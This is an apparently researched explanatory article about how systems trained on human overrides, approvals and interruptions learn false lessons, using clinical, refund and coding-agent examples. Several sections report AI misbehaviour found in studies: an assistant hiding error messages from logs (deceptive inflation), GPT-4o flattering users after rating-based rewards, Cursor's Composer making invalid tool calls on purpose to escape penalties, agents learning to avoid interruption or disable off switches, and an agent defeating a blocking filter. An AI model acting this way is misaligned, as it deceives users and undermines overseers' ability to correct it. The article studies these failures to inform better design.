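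*Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022) treats prevented harm as a fundamentally different phenomenon that needs different methods. Prevented harm leads a model to underestimate risk, while predictions that cause harm lead it to overestimate risk. The same hospital could have both. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* notes that clinicians sometimes treat patients with a bad predicted outcome more aggressively, but may reserve a scarce or burdensome treatment for patients with a good predicted outcome.

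### How to read a missing harm

Prevention can hide the predictive value of a single measurement as well as that of a whole model. In *The early warning paradox*, Logan Ellis, Palmer and colleagues (2025) tested how well haemoglobin alone predicted death within 24 hours at King's College Hospital in London. Haemoglobin did no better than chance, even though a low level can be a sign of severe bleeding. A patient's age, which nobody can treat, predicted death far better.

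Logan Ellis and colleagues think haemoglobin looked useless because staff respond to it so effectively. Their experiment can't confirm this, since it can't show who would have died without treatment. If they are right, retraining on these records would teach a model to ignore one of the signs that staff can do the most about. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* similarly warns that updating on altered outcomes may remove useful signals.

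It would be just as wrong to assume that staff prevented every harm that didn't happen. Logan Ellis and colleagues cite two randomised trials of alerts for acute kidney injury. In both, the alerts changed how clinicians treated patients, but neither trial showed that patients did better. In one, mortality at non-teaching hospitals was higher with the alerts (15.6%) than without (8.6%). When no harm follows an alert, the alert may have been a success, a false alarm, or a true alarm about a patient who would have recovered anyway.

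To recover the true figure, a hospital has to estimate how many harms it prevented. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) derives formulas for this. For the share of alerts that are true, the correction adds the harms prevented per alert to the harms recorded per alert. In the example with 100 alerts, the true share is 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.40.

To make this addition, the hospital needs to know that staff prevented 30 harms, which depends on a good estimate of how well the treatment works. In simulations where that estimate was available, the corrected figures stayed close to the true values. Without the correction, the model appeared to get worse although it hadn't changed. Ansari and colleagues warn that a hospital might respond by updating or abandoning a model that works.

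### Reviewers' bias learned as judgement

A model trained on overrides can also learn the kind of bias found in the Deposit Guaranty case and in Albright's study of Kentucky judges. Neither measured what a model would learn from those overrides, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

A system that learns from biased rejections could become more biased than the people who made them. Suppose a system proposes releasing defendants from two groups who are equally likely to return to court, and judges reject 10% of the proposals for one group and 20% for the other. If engineers program the system to propose release only where judges have approved at least 85% of similar proposals, it will propose release for everyone in the first group and nobody in the second. The gap of 10 percentage points in the judges' decisions becomes a gap of 100 points in the system's proposals. This can happen even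 if the system isn't told which group a defendant belongs to, since a neighbourhood or type of charge may reveal enough.

Using only the best reviewers wouldn't necessarily help. If experienced clinicians share a habit from the same training, giving their responses more weight teaches the system that habit faster. Singh and colleagues call this amplification bias. They also worry that a system might treat a skilled clinician's rejection of a drug for a minority patient as especially reliable, and learn to withhold the drug from similar patients who need it just as much. Their scheme doesn't yet include a safeguard against this.

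Bias can also enter the data before any override. Logan Ellis and colleagues give the example of a hospital that never sends certain groups of patients to intensive care. A model trained to predict transfers to intensive care could learn that those patients don't need it.

### Why a dropped proposal may never return

Many false lessons would be temporary if later responses corrected them. But reviewers can't approve a proposal that the system has stopped making. Singh and colleagues illustrate this with an organisation that has trained its clinicians to send too few patients to cardiologists:

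1. The clinicians reject most proposals to refer a patient.
2. The reward model gives referrals a lower score.
3. The system proposes referrals less often, and eventually not at all.
4. Some patients who need a cardiologist get worse. The records show their decline, but nothing connects it to a referral that the system never proposed.
5. The next batch of training data contains no approved referrals, so the score stays low.

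Even random variation can start this process. Suppose a system uses Gaikwad and Doke's update rule with η at 0.1, so that each override cuts a proposal's score by a tenth, and it makes a proposal only while the score is at least 0.6. If operators approve a proposal 80% of the time and its score is 0.80, three overrides in a row would lower the score to 0.72, 0.65 and then 0.58, and the system would stop making that proposal.

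Five overrides in a row are enough to make the system drop the proposal, whatever its starting score. If each response is independent, any given five responses have only a 1 in 3,125 chance of all being overrides, but such a run is certain to happen eventually. On average, the system would drop the proposal within about 3,900 responses. After that, the proposal gets no more responses, so its score can't change. A run of bad luck can therefore remove a good proposal permanently.

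The usual measures of success may improve when a system stops making proposals that people often reject. Suppose clinicians reject 70 of 100 proposed cardiology referrals and 90 of 900 other proposals, an override rate of 16%. Once the system stops proposing the referrals, the rate falls to 10%. But if 40 of those 100 patients needed a cardiologist, the system will now propose no referral for 40 similar patients who need one, and the override rate doesn't measure these omissions.

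This is hard to reconcile with another of Singh and colleagues' claims, that override data becomes more valuable over time. They expect the system to improve where it has enough data, so that the remaining overrides concentrate on the cases it still gets wrong. That may well happen for the proposals it continues to make. But overrides also become rarer when the system stops making good proposals, which is itself an error. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that this failure is difficult to detect from inside the system.

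A system that has stopped making a kind of proposal can sometimes still be corrected. A clinician may refer a patient unprompted, or reject a different proposal and choose a referral instead. If the log records what clinicians do as well as how they respond to its proposals, the system can learn from those referrals. A content-moderation system that sends only flagged posts to reviewers gets no such correction for the posts it no longer flags, so someone would have to audit those posts to find the errors.

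Predictive policing provides a more extreme example. Adam and colleagues' 2020 paper describes how Danielle Ensign and colleagues analyzed two areas with slightly different crime rates. If a city assigns police in proportion to the crimes they discover, and ignores the crimes that residents report, it eventually sends all its police to the area with the slightly higher rate. Police discover crimes only where they patrol, so the records increasingly seem to justify sending them there.

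### Whether large volumes average out the errors

Thousands of overrides together should give the right answer, even if individual ones are unreliable, as long as reviewers' errors are independent of one another. Suppose reviewers would approve a proposal 80% of the time if they never slipped, but each response has a 10% chance of being the opposite of what the reviewer intended. The expected approval rate is then 74%, which understates the support for the proposal but still shows that most reviewers favour it. The standard error is about 4.4 percentage points with 100 responses and about 0.4 with 10,000, so a larger log makes the majority clearer.

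Independent human corrections can also slow the feedback loop in which a model's errors become its training data. In 2022 simulations by Adam and colleagues, correcting a random half of the false alarms that corrupt the records preserved the model's performance better than halving them with a stricter threshold. This was because random correction caught some false alarms that the model was confident about, while the stricter threshold removed only those near the cutoff.

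Errors that reviewers share behave differently. Suppose everyone undervalues a drug by an amount *b*, and each of *n* reviewers adds an independent personal error with variance σ². The expected squared error of their average is

b² + σ²/n

If *b* is 1 and σ² is 4, the error is 2 with four reviewers and 1.01 with 400. The extra 396 reviewers almost eliminate the personal errors but don't reduce the shared one, so even with 40,000 reviewers the error would be slightly more than 1.

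Most of the errors in this section are shared across many records. Clinicians at the same clinic may all lack experience with the same drug, every reviewer at a shop may follow the same contract, and successful treatment always changes the record in the same direction. A larger log from the same place would only increase the system's confidence in the wrong answer. Adam and colleagues (2022) tested this kind of problem and found that various learning techniques, including some designed for unreliable labels, couldn't handle errors that followed the model's own mistakes.

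Even random errors can distort a system's estimates when the event it predicts is rare. If 100 of 10,000 transactions are fraudulent and reviewers mistakenly mark 1% of the honest ones as fraud, they add 99 false cases to the 100 real ones. A model trained on these labels might still rank transactions correctly, but it would estimate nearly twice as much fraud as there is, and collecting more transactions would not fix this.

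Combining logs from many organisations helps with local errors. If one clinic has inexperienced staff and twenty others don't, the pooled responses will probably still favour the drug. Pooling doesn't correct a habit that the whole profession shares, and it can make a model worse at following local rules. Suppose one shop's contract requires it to refund 80% of large orders, while another shop of the same size has no contract and refunds none. A model trained on both logs without knowing which shop each claim came from would learn a refund rate of 40%. With a cut-off of 50%, it would refuse to refund any large order at either shop, including those the first shop's contract requires it to refund.

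## What approvals wrongly teach, and how systems learn to avoid rejection

A training method that counts each rejection against a proposal usually counts each approval in its favour. Counting an approval this way is a mistake if the reviewer would have approved almost anything or couldn't see what was wrong. A system trained on people's responses can also raise its score without getting better at its task, by avoiding whatever people tend to reject.

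### Approvals of actions nobody asked for

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested how people without software backgrounds supervise an AI agent through a simulated day of email, a trip to the airport and other errands. Of the agent's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as reading private messages. In one of three conditions, 34 people had to allow or deny every action. They approved 94.1% of the necessary actions, but also 40.3% of the overreaching ones (96 of 238).

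These 34 people's denials were much more informative than their approvals. They allowed 352 necessary actions and 96 overreaching ones, so about one in five approvals was for an action outside the task. They denied 22 necessary actions and 142 overreaching ones, so 87% of denials blocked real overreach.

The approval rate depended heavily on the action. Thirty of the 34 participants let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, but only 7 let it post publicly that the user was travelling. Yan counts both as overreach because neither was part of the task, yet some participants may have welcomed the phone call. An approval could mean that the action was part of the job, that the person didn't mind it, or that they hadn't looked closely. If engineers assume the first, they will train the agent to do more than people ask.

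In the second condition, a language model let 8 actions through and passed the other 10 to the participant, including all 7 overreaching ones. People approved 46.1% of the overreaching actions, even though most of the requests they saw were for overreaching actions. In the third, participants wrote their own rules in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions that were referred to them. This rate leaves out actions that their other rules had already settled, so it isn't strictly comparable. Participants reported a high sense of control in all three conditions.

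People who had to approve every action spent an average of about eight seconds on each, but no real money or data was at stake. They might look harder at a request to read their actual bank account.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's proposal without checking it. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes a randomised trial, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026, in which 48 physicians classified heart sounds with help from an AI. As the researchers lowered the AI's reliability from 90% to 60%, 50% and finally 0%, the physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only 12.5% of the physicians volunteered that the system had got worse, and only 37.5% said so when asked directly.

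By the last stage, all the advice the physicians approved was wrong. They must still have rejected much of the advice they received, because they were right 58% of the time. But most of them didn't report that the system was failing, so a hospital that relied on such reports would have heard from only about one in eight.

One group had to form their own view before seeing the AI's answer, a common suggestion for reducing automation bias. This didn't improve their performance, and in the last stage they did worse than the group that saw the AI's answer first (52% against 65%). Neely reports that the researchers call their results initial evidence. The trial covered one diagnostic skill, 38% of the participants were still in training, and the AI failed more abruptly than most real systems do.

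Even experienced reviewers often approve errors. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. An expert's approval is therefore better evidence than a novice's, but giving experts' responses more weight, as Singh and colleagues propose, would still bring in many approvals of errors.

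Automation bias also varies between tasks and professions. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* reports a pilot study in which clinicians, most of them nurses, accepted half of the incorrect recommendations. It contrasts this with a 2025 study of 223 dermatologists, who relied little on AI advice, and more on correct advice than on incorrect advice. The clinicians in the pilot reported lower average trust in the incorrect recommendations, but a log that records only "accept" or "reject" would not show this.

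### How much an approval tells an engineer

Bayes' rule shows how far an approval should change an engineer's mind. Take a system whose proposals are good 80% of the time, and a reviewer who approves 95% of good proposals and 90% of bad ones. Out of 1,000 proposals, she approves 760 of the 800 good ones and 180 of the 200 bad ones. The chance that an approved proposal is good is

760 / (760 + 180) ≈ 80.9%

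Before the reviewer looked, a proposal had an 80% chance of being good. Her rejections are more informative than her approvals. She rejects 40 good proposals and 20 bad ones, so a rejected proposal has a 67% chance of being good. An approval multiplies the odds that a proposal is good by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, while a rejection halves them. It would take about 13 independent approvals of the same proposal to cancel one rejection, and repeated approvals from one inattentive reviewer are hardly independent.

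The usual training methods don't make this correction. If engineers treat each approval as a preference for the proposal over some default action, the Bradley-Terry formula scores good proposals ln(95/5), or 2.94, above the default and bad ones ln(90/10), or 2.20, above it. The good ones still rank higher, so the scores could help a system choose between two proposals. But they are useless for deciding whether to propose anything, because bad proposals also score far above the default.

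The approval rate is also a poor warning that proposals are getting worse. This reviewer approves 94% of the proposals she sees. If the share of good proposals fell from 80% to 40%, her approval rate would fall only to 92%.

The log shows only the overall approval rate, so the 95% and 90% can't be calculated from it. A more careful reviewer who approves every good proposal and 70% of bad ones would also approve 94% of the total, but every proposal she rejected would be bad. To tell these two reviewers apart, a company has to know which proposals were bad. Neely suggests planting known errors among the cases and counting how many the reviewers catch.

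### Faults that reviewers can't see

A careful reviewer can still approve a bad action if they can't see the evidence of the fault. In the refund example, the reviewer knew about phone calls that the system had no record of. But an agent often has information that its user lacks, since it may work through files and web pages the user never opens.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what reinforcement learning from human feedback teaches in this situation. In one example, an assistant installs software and a person judges its work from a log. The assistant can keep error messages out of the log. If a package doesn't appear in the log, the person can't tell whether the assistant skipped it or tried, failed and hid the error.

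Some made-up values show when a person's feedback will favour hiding an error. Say that skipping the package is worth 0 to the person, a failure with a visible error is worth −5, and a failure with a hidden error is worth −6, because nobody will know to fix it. If the person thinks a silent log hides a failure with probability *p*, the silent log looks worth −6*p* to them. That is better than −5 whenever *p* is below 5/6 (about 83%), and their feedback will then favour hiding the error.

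The standard training method assumes that people judge what actually happened, but here it learns how good things look to them. Lang and colleagues prove a result about cases where the policy that looks best isn't truly the best, and the truly best policy doesn't look best. (The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same observations.) Compared with the truly best policy, the one that looks best must then do at least one of two things:

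- It looks better while leading people to overestimate its results by more, which they call deceptive inflation.
- It gets worse results while reducing the amount by which people underestimate it, which they call overjustification.

Trusting reviewers can end up with hidden errors, but more suspicion doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because it can teach the assistant to pad its output. In another of their examples, a successful installation shows no message by default, but the assistant can choose to produce a long, detailed log that the person would rather not read. If the person suspects that silence means skipped work, they rate the assistant higher for producing the log, so it learns to do so.

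Engineers could instead model what the person sees and believes, and use that model in training. Lang and colleagues tried this with a simulated person in four settings. The ordinary method never found the best policy, while the corrected method found it in three settings, though the researchers attributed one of those successes to luck. In the fourth, a successful installation looked the same whether or not the assistant had been suppressing errors, so even unlimited feedback couldn't show which had happened. The method also needs an accurate account of what people believe when a log shows nothing, which real companies rarely have.

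### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

A chatbot's users can judge at once whether a reply pleases them, but they may need weeks to find out whether the advice was good. In late April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered people and could encourage their anger or impulsive plans.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the model's increased flattery partly to users' ratings. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with more recent data and changes to how the model used memory. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The ratings probably increased the flattery further, because users sometimes favour agreeable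 replies.

OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had said more simply that the company focused too much on short-term feedback. Neither account reports a test with the ratings removed, so it's hard to say how much of the flattery the ratings caused. OpenAI still considers them useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

The checks before release missed the problem partly because one of them relied on the same kind of evidence as the training. OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, and its measures for such trials include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which favour a model that has learned to please people. Those users seemed to like the model, so OpenAI released it even though some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage.

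### How Cursor's Tab learned to withhold suggestions

Some systems learn to avoid rejection by staying silent. Cursor is a code editor with a feature called Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit and displays it as a suggestion. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains how the company trains Tab on users' responses. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, a suggestion earns on average

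0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

This is positive only when *p* is above 25%, so the best policy is to make suggestions only above that threshold. The threshold depends entirely on the chosen rewards. If Cursor doubled the penalty for a rejection to 0.5, the threshold would rise to 40%.

Cursor trains Tab with a policy gradient method, which lets the model vary its behaviour and then makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely. Cursor reports that the resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If both figures are relative changes, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and had to dismiss far fewer.

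The same reward would do more damage where people reject proposals for reasons unrelated to merit. In the heart-drug example, new nurse practitioners approve the drug 20% of the time, so proposing it to them would earn −0.05 on average, which would lead to suppression bias.

Jain contrasts Tab's training with a method that GitHub's Copilot, a rival coding assistant, used in 2022. A separate model scored each suggestion, and Copilot hid those that scored below 15%. Engineers can store the suggestions that a filter like this hides and check whether any were good, but they can't check suggestions that a model has learned not to produce.

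### How Composer escaped penalties

Cursor's coding agent, Composer, learned unwanted ways to avoid a bad score. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company turns users' responses into rewards and releases a new version of the agent as often as every five hours.

Composer issues tool calls, which are commands to read a file or run a program. At first, Cursor dropped training examples that contained an invalid tool call. Composer then learned to make invalid calls on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task, because the failure would not count against it.

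Suppose an honest attempt at a hard task scores 1 if it succeeds and −1 if it fails, and it succeeds 30% of the time. Honest attempts then score −0.4 on average, so training makes them less likely. Broken calls that are dropped from the training data get no score, so training never discourages them, and the model makes more of them as it makes fewer honest attempts. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping broken calls in the data as negative examples.

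Dropping records, even just to clean the data, gives the system an incentive to influence which ones are dropped, if it can. Singh and colleagues' plan to discard rejections caused by lack of time could in principle create this incentive. A system that made its most doubtful proposals to the busiest clinicians would avoid the penalty for many of them.

Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because part of its reward depended on the edits it made and it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never favored a risky edit over another question. Without a correction, the rate of editing would have fallen steeply. Cursor noticed the decline through its own monitoring and changed the reward function to stop it.

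Jackson and colleagues accept that this kind of exploitation is a bigger risk when a company trains a model on live use, but they argue that it's also harder for the model to get away with. In a simulated environment, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users are trying to get something done and are less forgiving, so each attempt to cheat in effect becomes a bug report.

This is partly true, because a programmer will notice a coding agent that keeps asking questions and never writes code. But in the account of the clarifying questions, engineers caught the problem through monitoring, and the users' responses were part of the reward that had produced it. The argument also depends on users being able to recognise bad behaviour, and the people who tried the GPT-4o update mostly liked it.

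Cursor's measured improvements are open to a similar doubt. Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often than the previous version's, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. Better code could produce both results, but so could leaving the hardest edits to users.

### How interruptions can bias learning

An interruption can teach a system to avoid people even if it carries no penalty. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for carrying in a box from outside, which is the more important job. It rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside to protect it, so it earns nothing. A trip outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, less than the 0.6 for sorting. The robot learns to stay inside, even though nothing was wrong with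 its reward.

Orseau and Armstrong wanted robots to learn as if nobody would ever interrupt them again. They proposed treating an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's own behaviour, rather than as an event in its environment. In the warehouse, the robot would be treated as if it had chosen to stand still when it rains. Whether it then learns to stay inside depends on how its algorithm estimates the value of an action.

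Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard algorithms that keep a table of values, *Q*, for every action in every situation. After each step, both move the value of the action just taken part of the way towards a target:

- Q-learning: reward + γ × the value of the best next action
- Sarsa: reward + γ × the value of the next action actually taken

The factor γ makes later rewards count for less. This example sets it to 1 to keep the numbers simple. The robot can either sort one box for a reward of 0.6, or go outside for a reward of 0 and then carry a box in for a reward of 1. Once the robot is outside, carrying the box is worth 1 and standing still is worth 0.

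Q-learning updates the value of going outside using the best next action, which is to carry the box, even on days when a person forces the robot to stand still. Each update moves the value towards 0 + 1, so it settles at 1 and the robot keeps going out. Sarsa uses the action that actually followed, which is worth 1 on dry days and 0 on wet ones. The value therefore settles around 0.5, and the robot stays in to sort boxes.

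A small change removes this bias from Sarsa. When a person interrupts the robot, the update ignores the forced action and uses one drawn from the robot's own policy. Orseau and Armstrong prove that this version and Q-learning both learn the right behaviour in the long run, as long as the robot keeps trying every action in every situation. If people always stopped the robot at the door, it would never learn the value of carrying a box. The proofs therefore allow the chance of interruption to approach certainty only gradually.

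This protection doesn't apply when the reward penalises the interruption itself, as the −1 used by Luo and colleagues does. A Q-learning system would then learn to avoid interruptions as it would any other penalty.

Q-learning is off-policy, meaning that it can learn about one policy while following another, and Sarsa is on-policy. Researchers often use this distinction to explain why the two algorithms respond differently to interruptions, but the explanation doesn't always hold. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) uses it to separate safe algorithms from unsafe ones, and puts policy gradient methods, the family that Cursor used for Tab, on the unsafe side with Sarsa. Langlois and Everitt (2021) show in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* that a version of Sarsa that always draws the next action from the robot's own policy is still on-policy, yet ignores interruptions just as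 Q-learning does.

Langlois and Everitt's analysis covers any case in which the action carried out differs from the one the algorithm chose. Methods that only search for the policy that earns the most total reward adapt fully to such changes, which gives them two bad incentives. They can favour policies that steer towards situations with less interference, for instance by disabling an off switch. They can also favour policies that look acceptable to an overseer but aren't. Langlois and Everitt cite an experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which an agent learned to produce inputs that defeated the filter meant to block its actions.

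Ignoring interference also has drawbacks. An algorithm that learns as if every chosen action will go ahead won't learn to avoid damaging its own motors. It also learns nothing when a person stops it because its plan was bad, which is the kind of correction Luo and colleagues wanted their robot to learn from. In the warehouse, rain caused the interruption, so the robot should ignore it. Interruptions of coding agents such as Claude Code have different causes, so an algorithm that ignores all of them loses the useful corrections, and one that learns from all of them also learns from users who just wanted to take over.

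## What to record when a reviewer overrides

Unless the log records what caused each interruption, engineers can't make a system ignore those caused by rain and learn from those caused by a bad plan. Software can capture most of what they need without asking the reviewer. The main exception is the reviewer's reason, which tends to be the least reliable part of the log.

### One refund claim, field by field

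In this made-up record, a reviewer at the refund shop rejects a proposal to refuse a refund because she knows about a phone call. The last column lists which explanations each field helps to tell apart.

| Field | Entry | What it helps to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| Input as the system received it | Kettle, $60, delivered 3 March; refund claim on 20 March; no earlier contact from the customer | Missing context and system error |
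| Proposal | Refuse: 72% chance that the claim is false, limit at 50% | A misplaced limit and a wrong estimate |
| What the reviewer saw | The proposal, the 72% and the phone notes, which she opened before deciding | An informed response and a blind one |
| Response | Rejected after 95 seconds | A rejection, a modification and a case nobody reached |
| Action taken instead | Paid $60 in full | The many alternatives that a bare "reject" leaves open |
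| Reviewer's role | Refund agent R7, may pay up to $200 | Disagreement and lack of authority |
| Versions | Model 3.2, refund policy of 1 February | A current fault or rule and one that has since changed |
| Reason | "I know something the system didn't have": customer phoned on 5 March, kettle won't switch off | Causes that look the same in every other field |
| Later outcome | 2 April: repair workshop confirms the fault | A good override and a mistaken one |

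If the input had included the phone call, the same rejection would point to a system error. If there had been no call and the estimate had been 55%, the more likely cause would be a misplaced limit.

The software has to save a copy of the input when the system makes its proposal. Suppose the shop starts sending phone notes to the system in April, and an engineer then rebuilds the input for a March proposal from the database. The rebuilt input will include a note the system never received, and the system will appear to have failed to use it. A rebuilt input would also have hidden the zeros that Allegheny County's screening tool received in place of families' histories.

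The action can change after the reviewer responds. For example, physicians in Seoul re-entered orders they had dropped. Checking the action again a few days later would catch such changes.

The outcome field needs an "unknown" option and a note of how the shop learned the outcome. If the reviewer had confirmed the refusal, probably nobody would have examined the kettle, and an engineer could easily mistake the empty field for evidence that the decision was correct.

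### CHAP, a common format for review records

Companies often keep this information in scattered places, such as chat threads and ticket comments. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026) proposes a common format for it. A reviewer can approve, reject, override, abstain or escalate. In CHAP, "override" means only that the reviewer approves a changed version of the proposal. The options to abstain and escalate are useful because without them, a reviewer who thinks she shouldn't decide a case looks the same as one who never opened it.

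For each modification, CHAP stores the original proposal, a list of the exact changes, the final version, the reviewer, a written rationale, the relevant policies and the time. It also stores short tags that engineers can count, such as "false-positive". The modification format has no field for the later outcome, so a company would have to link the outcome itself.

A field called intent_preserved records whether a modification kept the original decision. It is true if the reviewer only expressed the decision better, as when she softens the tone of a reply to an angry customer. It is false if she substituted a different decision, as in CHAP's illustration of a senior lawyer who raises a liability cap from 12 months' fees to 24 because the client belongs to a group with fixed terms.

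Shahid and colleagues argue that wording edits and changed decisions need different fixes. If reviewers mostly refine the wording around one policy clause, the system probably reaches the right decision but has a poor template or retrieves the wrong text. If they mostly replace the system's decision with their own, the policy may be ambiguous or the system may lack information about the case.

This is a sensible distinction for drafts and contracts, but it adds no information when the only choice is between paying and refusing. All 60 reversals in the refund shop's month would have the value "false", whatever their cause. The field also has one value for a whole modification, even when it contains several changes. In CHAP's example of a damaged order, the reviewer warms the tone and adds a sentence about a goodwill credit, and the record marks the intent as preserved. An engineer who counted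 only that field would miss a change that could cost money.

CHAP is a public draft. Its two implementations, written in different programming languages, pass the same technical tests, which shows that they handle messages consistently. Shahid and colleagues have not yet tested it in real workplaces, so there is no evidence yet that the records lead to better repairs. They also warn that structured reviews could overburden people or encourage them to approve mechanically.

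### Reasons from a menu

A menu of fixed reasons is quick to use and its answers are easy to count, but many reviewers skip it or choose whatever dismisses the message. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* reports that staff in two Saudi hospitals gave no reason for 37.7% of overridden alerts and chose "physician approved override" for another 43.3%. That answer shows at most who authorised the override. Staff typed their own text in less than 0.5% of cases, and 68% of those entries were nonsense such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh".

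"Other" often tells you little about why a reviewer overrode the system, too. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, primary-care clinicians chose it for 98 of 496 overrides but typed an explanation for only 18.

Even a careful reviewer can only choose from the answers on the menu. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* covers an alert about blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. In 650 of 742 overrides (88%), clinicians chose one of three answers: they would measure the pressure again, review the chart or talk to the patient. All three describe what the clinician will do next, so they belong in the action field. The 98 comments that clinicians typed gave reasons for overriding, for example that they disagreed with the advice, the patient couldn't tolerate the drug or another doctor was responsible for the treatment.

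The way a hospital asks for override reasons also affects the answers. Two prescribing systems used the same database of drug interactions, but physicians entered coded reasons in one and free text in the other. The reasons matched only 46% of the time. Physicians who typed their reasons often explained why they thought an alert was inappropriate, but they also used 209 different wordings to say they would monitor the patient.

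A better menu for the refund shop would list these causes: "the system has a fact wrong," "I know something the system doesn't," "I can act with less certainty than the system requires," "a rule decides this," and "I can't do this now." Every choice should have a text box beside it. At the hospital in *Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from “Inaccurate Warning” Overrides*, clinicians who chose a coded reason couldn't add a comment, so those who marked an alert as inaccurate couldn't explain what was wrong with it.

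No menu will reveal the reviewer's own mistakes, because someone who has misread a purchase date doesn't know it.

### Faulty alerts behind angry comments

Free-text comments can be very useful when somebody follows them up. A student at a Boston hospital group noticed by chance that some override comments sounded furious. Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues then checked whether the complaints were justified (*Cranky comments*, 2018).

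Over almost two years, 282 alert rules fired at the hospital group, and 120 of them received at least 10 comments each. The researchers read up to 50 comments per rule and compared the alerts with the patients' charts and the rule's logic. They judged that 62 rules were broken, 13 could be improved and 45 worked properly. The comments led them to faults in 75 rules, 27% of all that fired.

One rule alerted clinicians when a patient taking digoxin, a heart drug, had low potassium or no recent potassium test. It also fired when the laboratory had entered a word such as "hemolyzed" instead of a number. Fixing this cut the alerts from 977 a week to 474. Another rule kept recommending a beta blocker to patients who already took carvedilol, which is one, because the drug database filed carvedilol under a different class. One clinician had replied to that rule with "you are stupid". A third rule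 recommended blood tests for patients whose only cyclosporine was in eye drops, because it didn't check how the patient took the drug.

Aaron and colleagues also tried to predict which rules had faults from the comments alone. They ranked the 120 rules in three ways and counted the faulty ones among the top 20, where a random order would put about 12:

| Ranking method | Faulty rules in the top 20 | AUC |
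|---|---|---|
| Share of alerts with a comment | 8 | 0.487 |
| Share of comments with angry words or punctuation | 16 | 0.723 |
| Share of comments that a trained classifier marked as worth investigating | 17 | 0.738 |

The tone of the comments was a fairly good guide, but their number was useless. The classifier did barely better than the word list, even though it needed many hand-labelled examples.

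The problem may have been less serious than 62 broken rules sounds, since a single alert that contradicted a rule's stated logic was enough to count the rule as broken. The count may also have missed broken rules, because the researchers didn't investigate the 162 rules with fewer than 10 comments, and nobody writes an override comment about an alert that failed to appear. Some comments also helped the researchers diagnose and fix the problem, as when a clinician pointed out that the cyclosporine was in eye drops. The researchers still checked the charts and the rule's logic before they called a rule broken.

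### Interviews and language models

A later interview can reveal more than a comment. When the refund shop's manager went through the 60 reversals with the reviewers, she could ask what they would have done without the phone note, to learn whether the note decided the outcome or only supported it. But people forget, and they may give a tidy reason for a decision they made in a hurry. It helps to hold the interview within a day or two and to show the reviewer the original screen.

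Language models can help summarise override comments when there are too many to read easily. Clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center wrote 85,886 in a year. In *Why do users override alerts?*, Liu, McCoy and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 a sample of 3,919 comments on eight alerts and asked it to group and summarise the reasons. Two physicians did the same by hand. Five experts then rated the summaries from 1 to 5 without knowing who had written them. GPT-4's summaries scored higher than the physicians' for completeness (3.4 against 2.7) and about the same for clarity, accuracy and usefulness.

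These ratings suggest that the summaries could help an engineer learn what people complain about, but they don't show that a model can identify the cause of a particular override. Liu and colleagues didn't test that, and the experts compared the summaries with the comments rather than with patients' charts. Newer models would probably write fuller summaries, but no model can recover a reason from a meaningless comment such as "Gjgfh".

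Singh and colleagues would infer the type of each override from patterns across many records, because clinicians don't label their own overrides as lack of skill or considered judgement. Whatever method a company uses, it should record the inferred cause in a separate field from the reviewer's own words, along with the version of the model that inferred it, so that the override can be reclassified when a better model is available.

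### What a reason costs the reviewer

The reason is the only one of the refund record's nine fields that the reviewer has to fill in by hand. At ten seconds for each of 60 reversals, that takes ten minutes a month, which is little to ask. Asking the same of the staff who overrode 98% of 850,672 medication alerts in 2023 would be unreasonable. It would take them more than 2,300 hours, and the Saudi figures suggest that many of the answers would be of little use.

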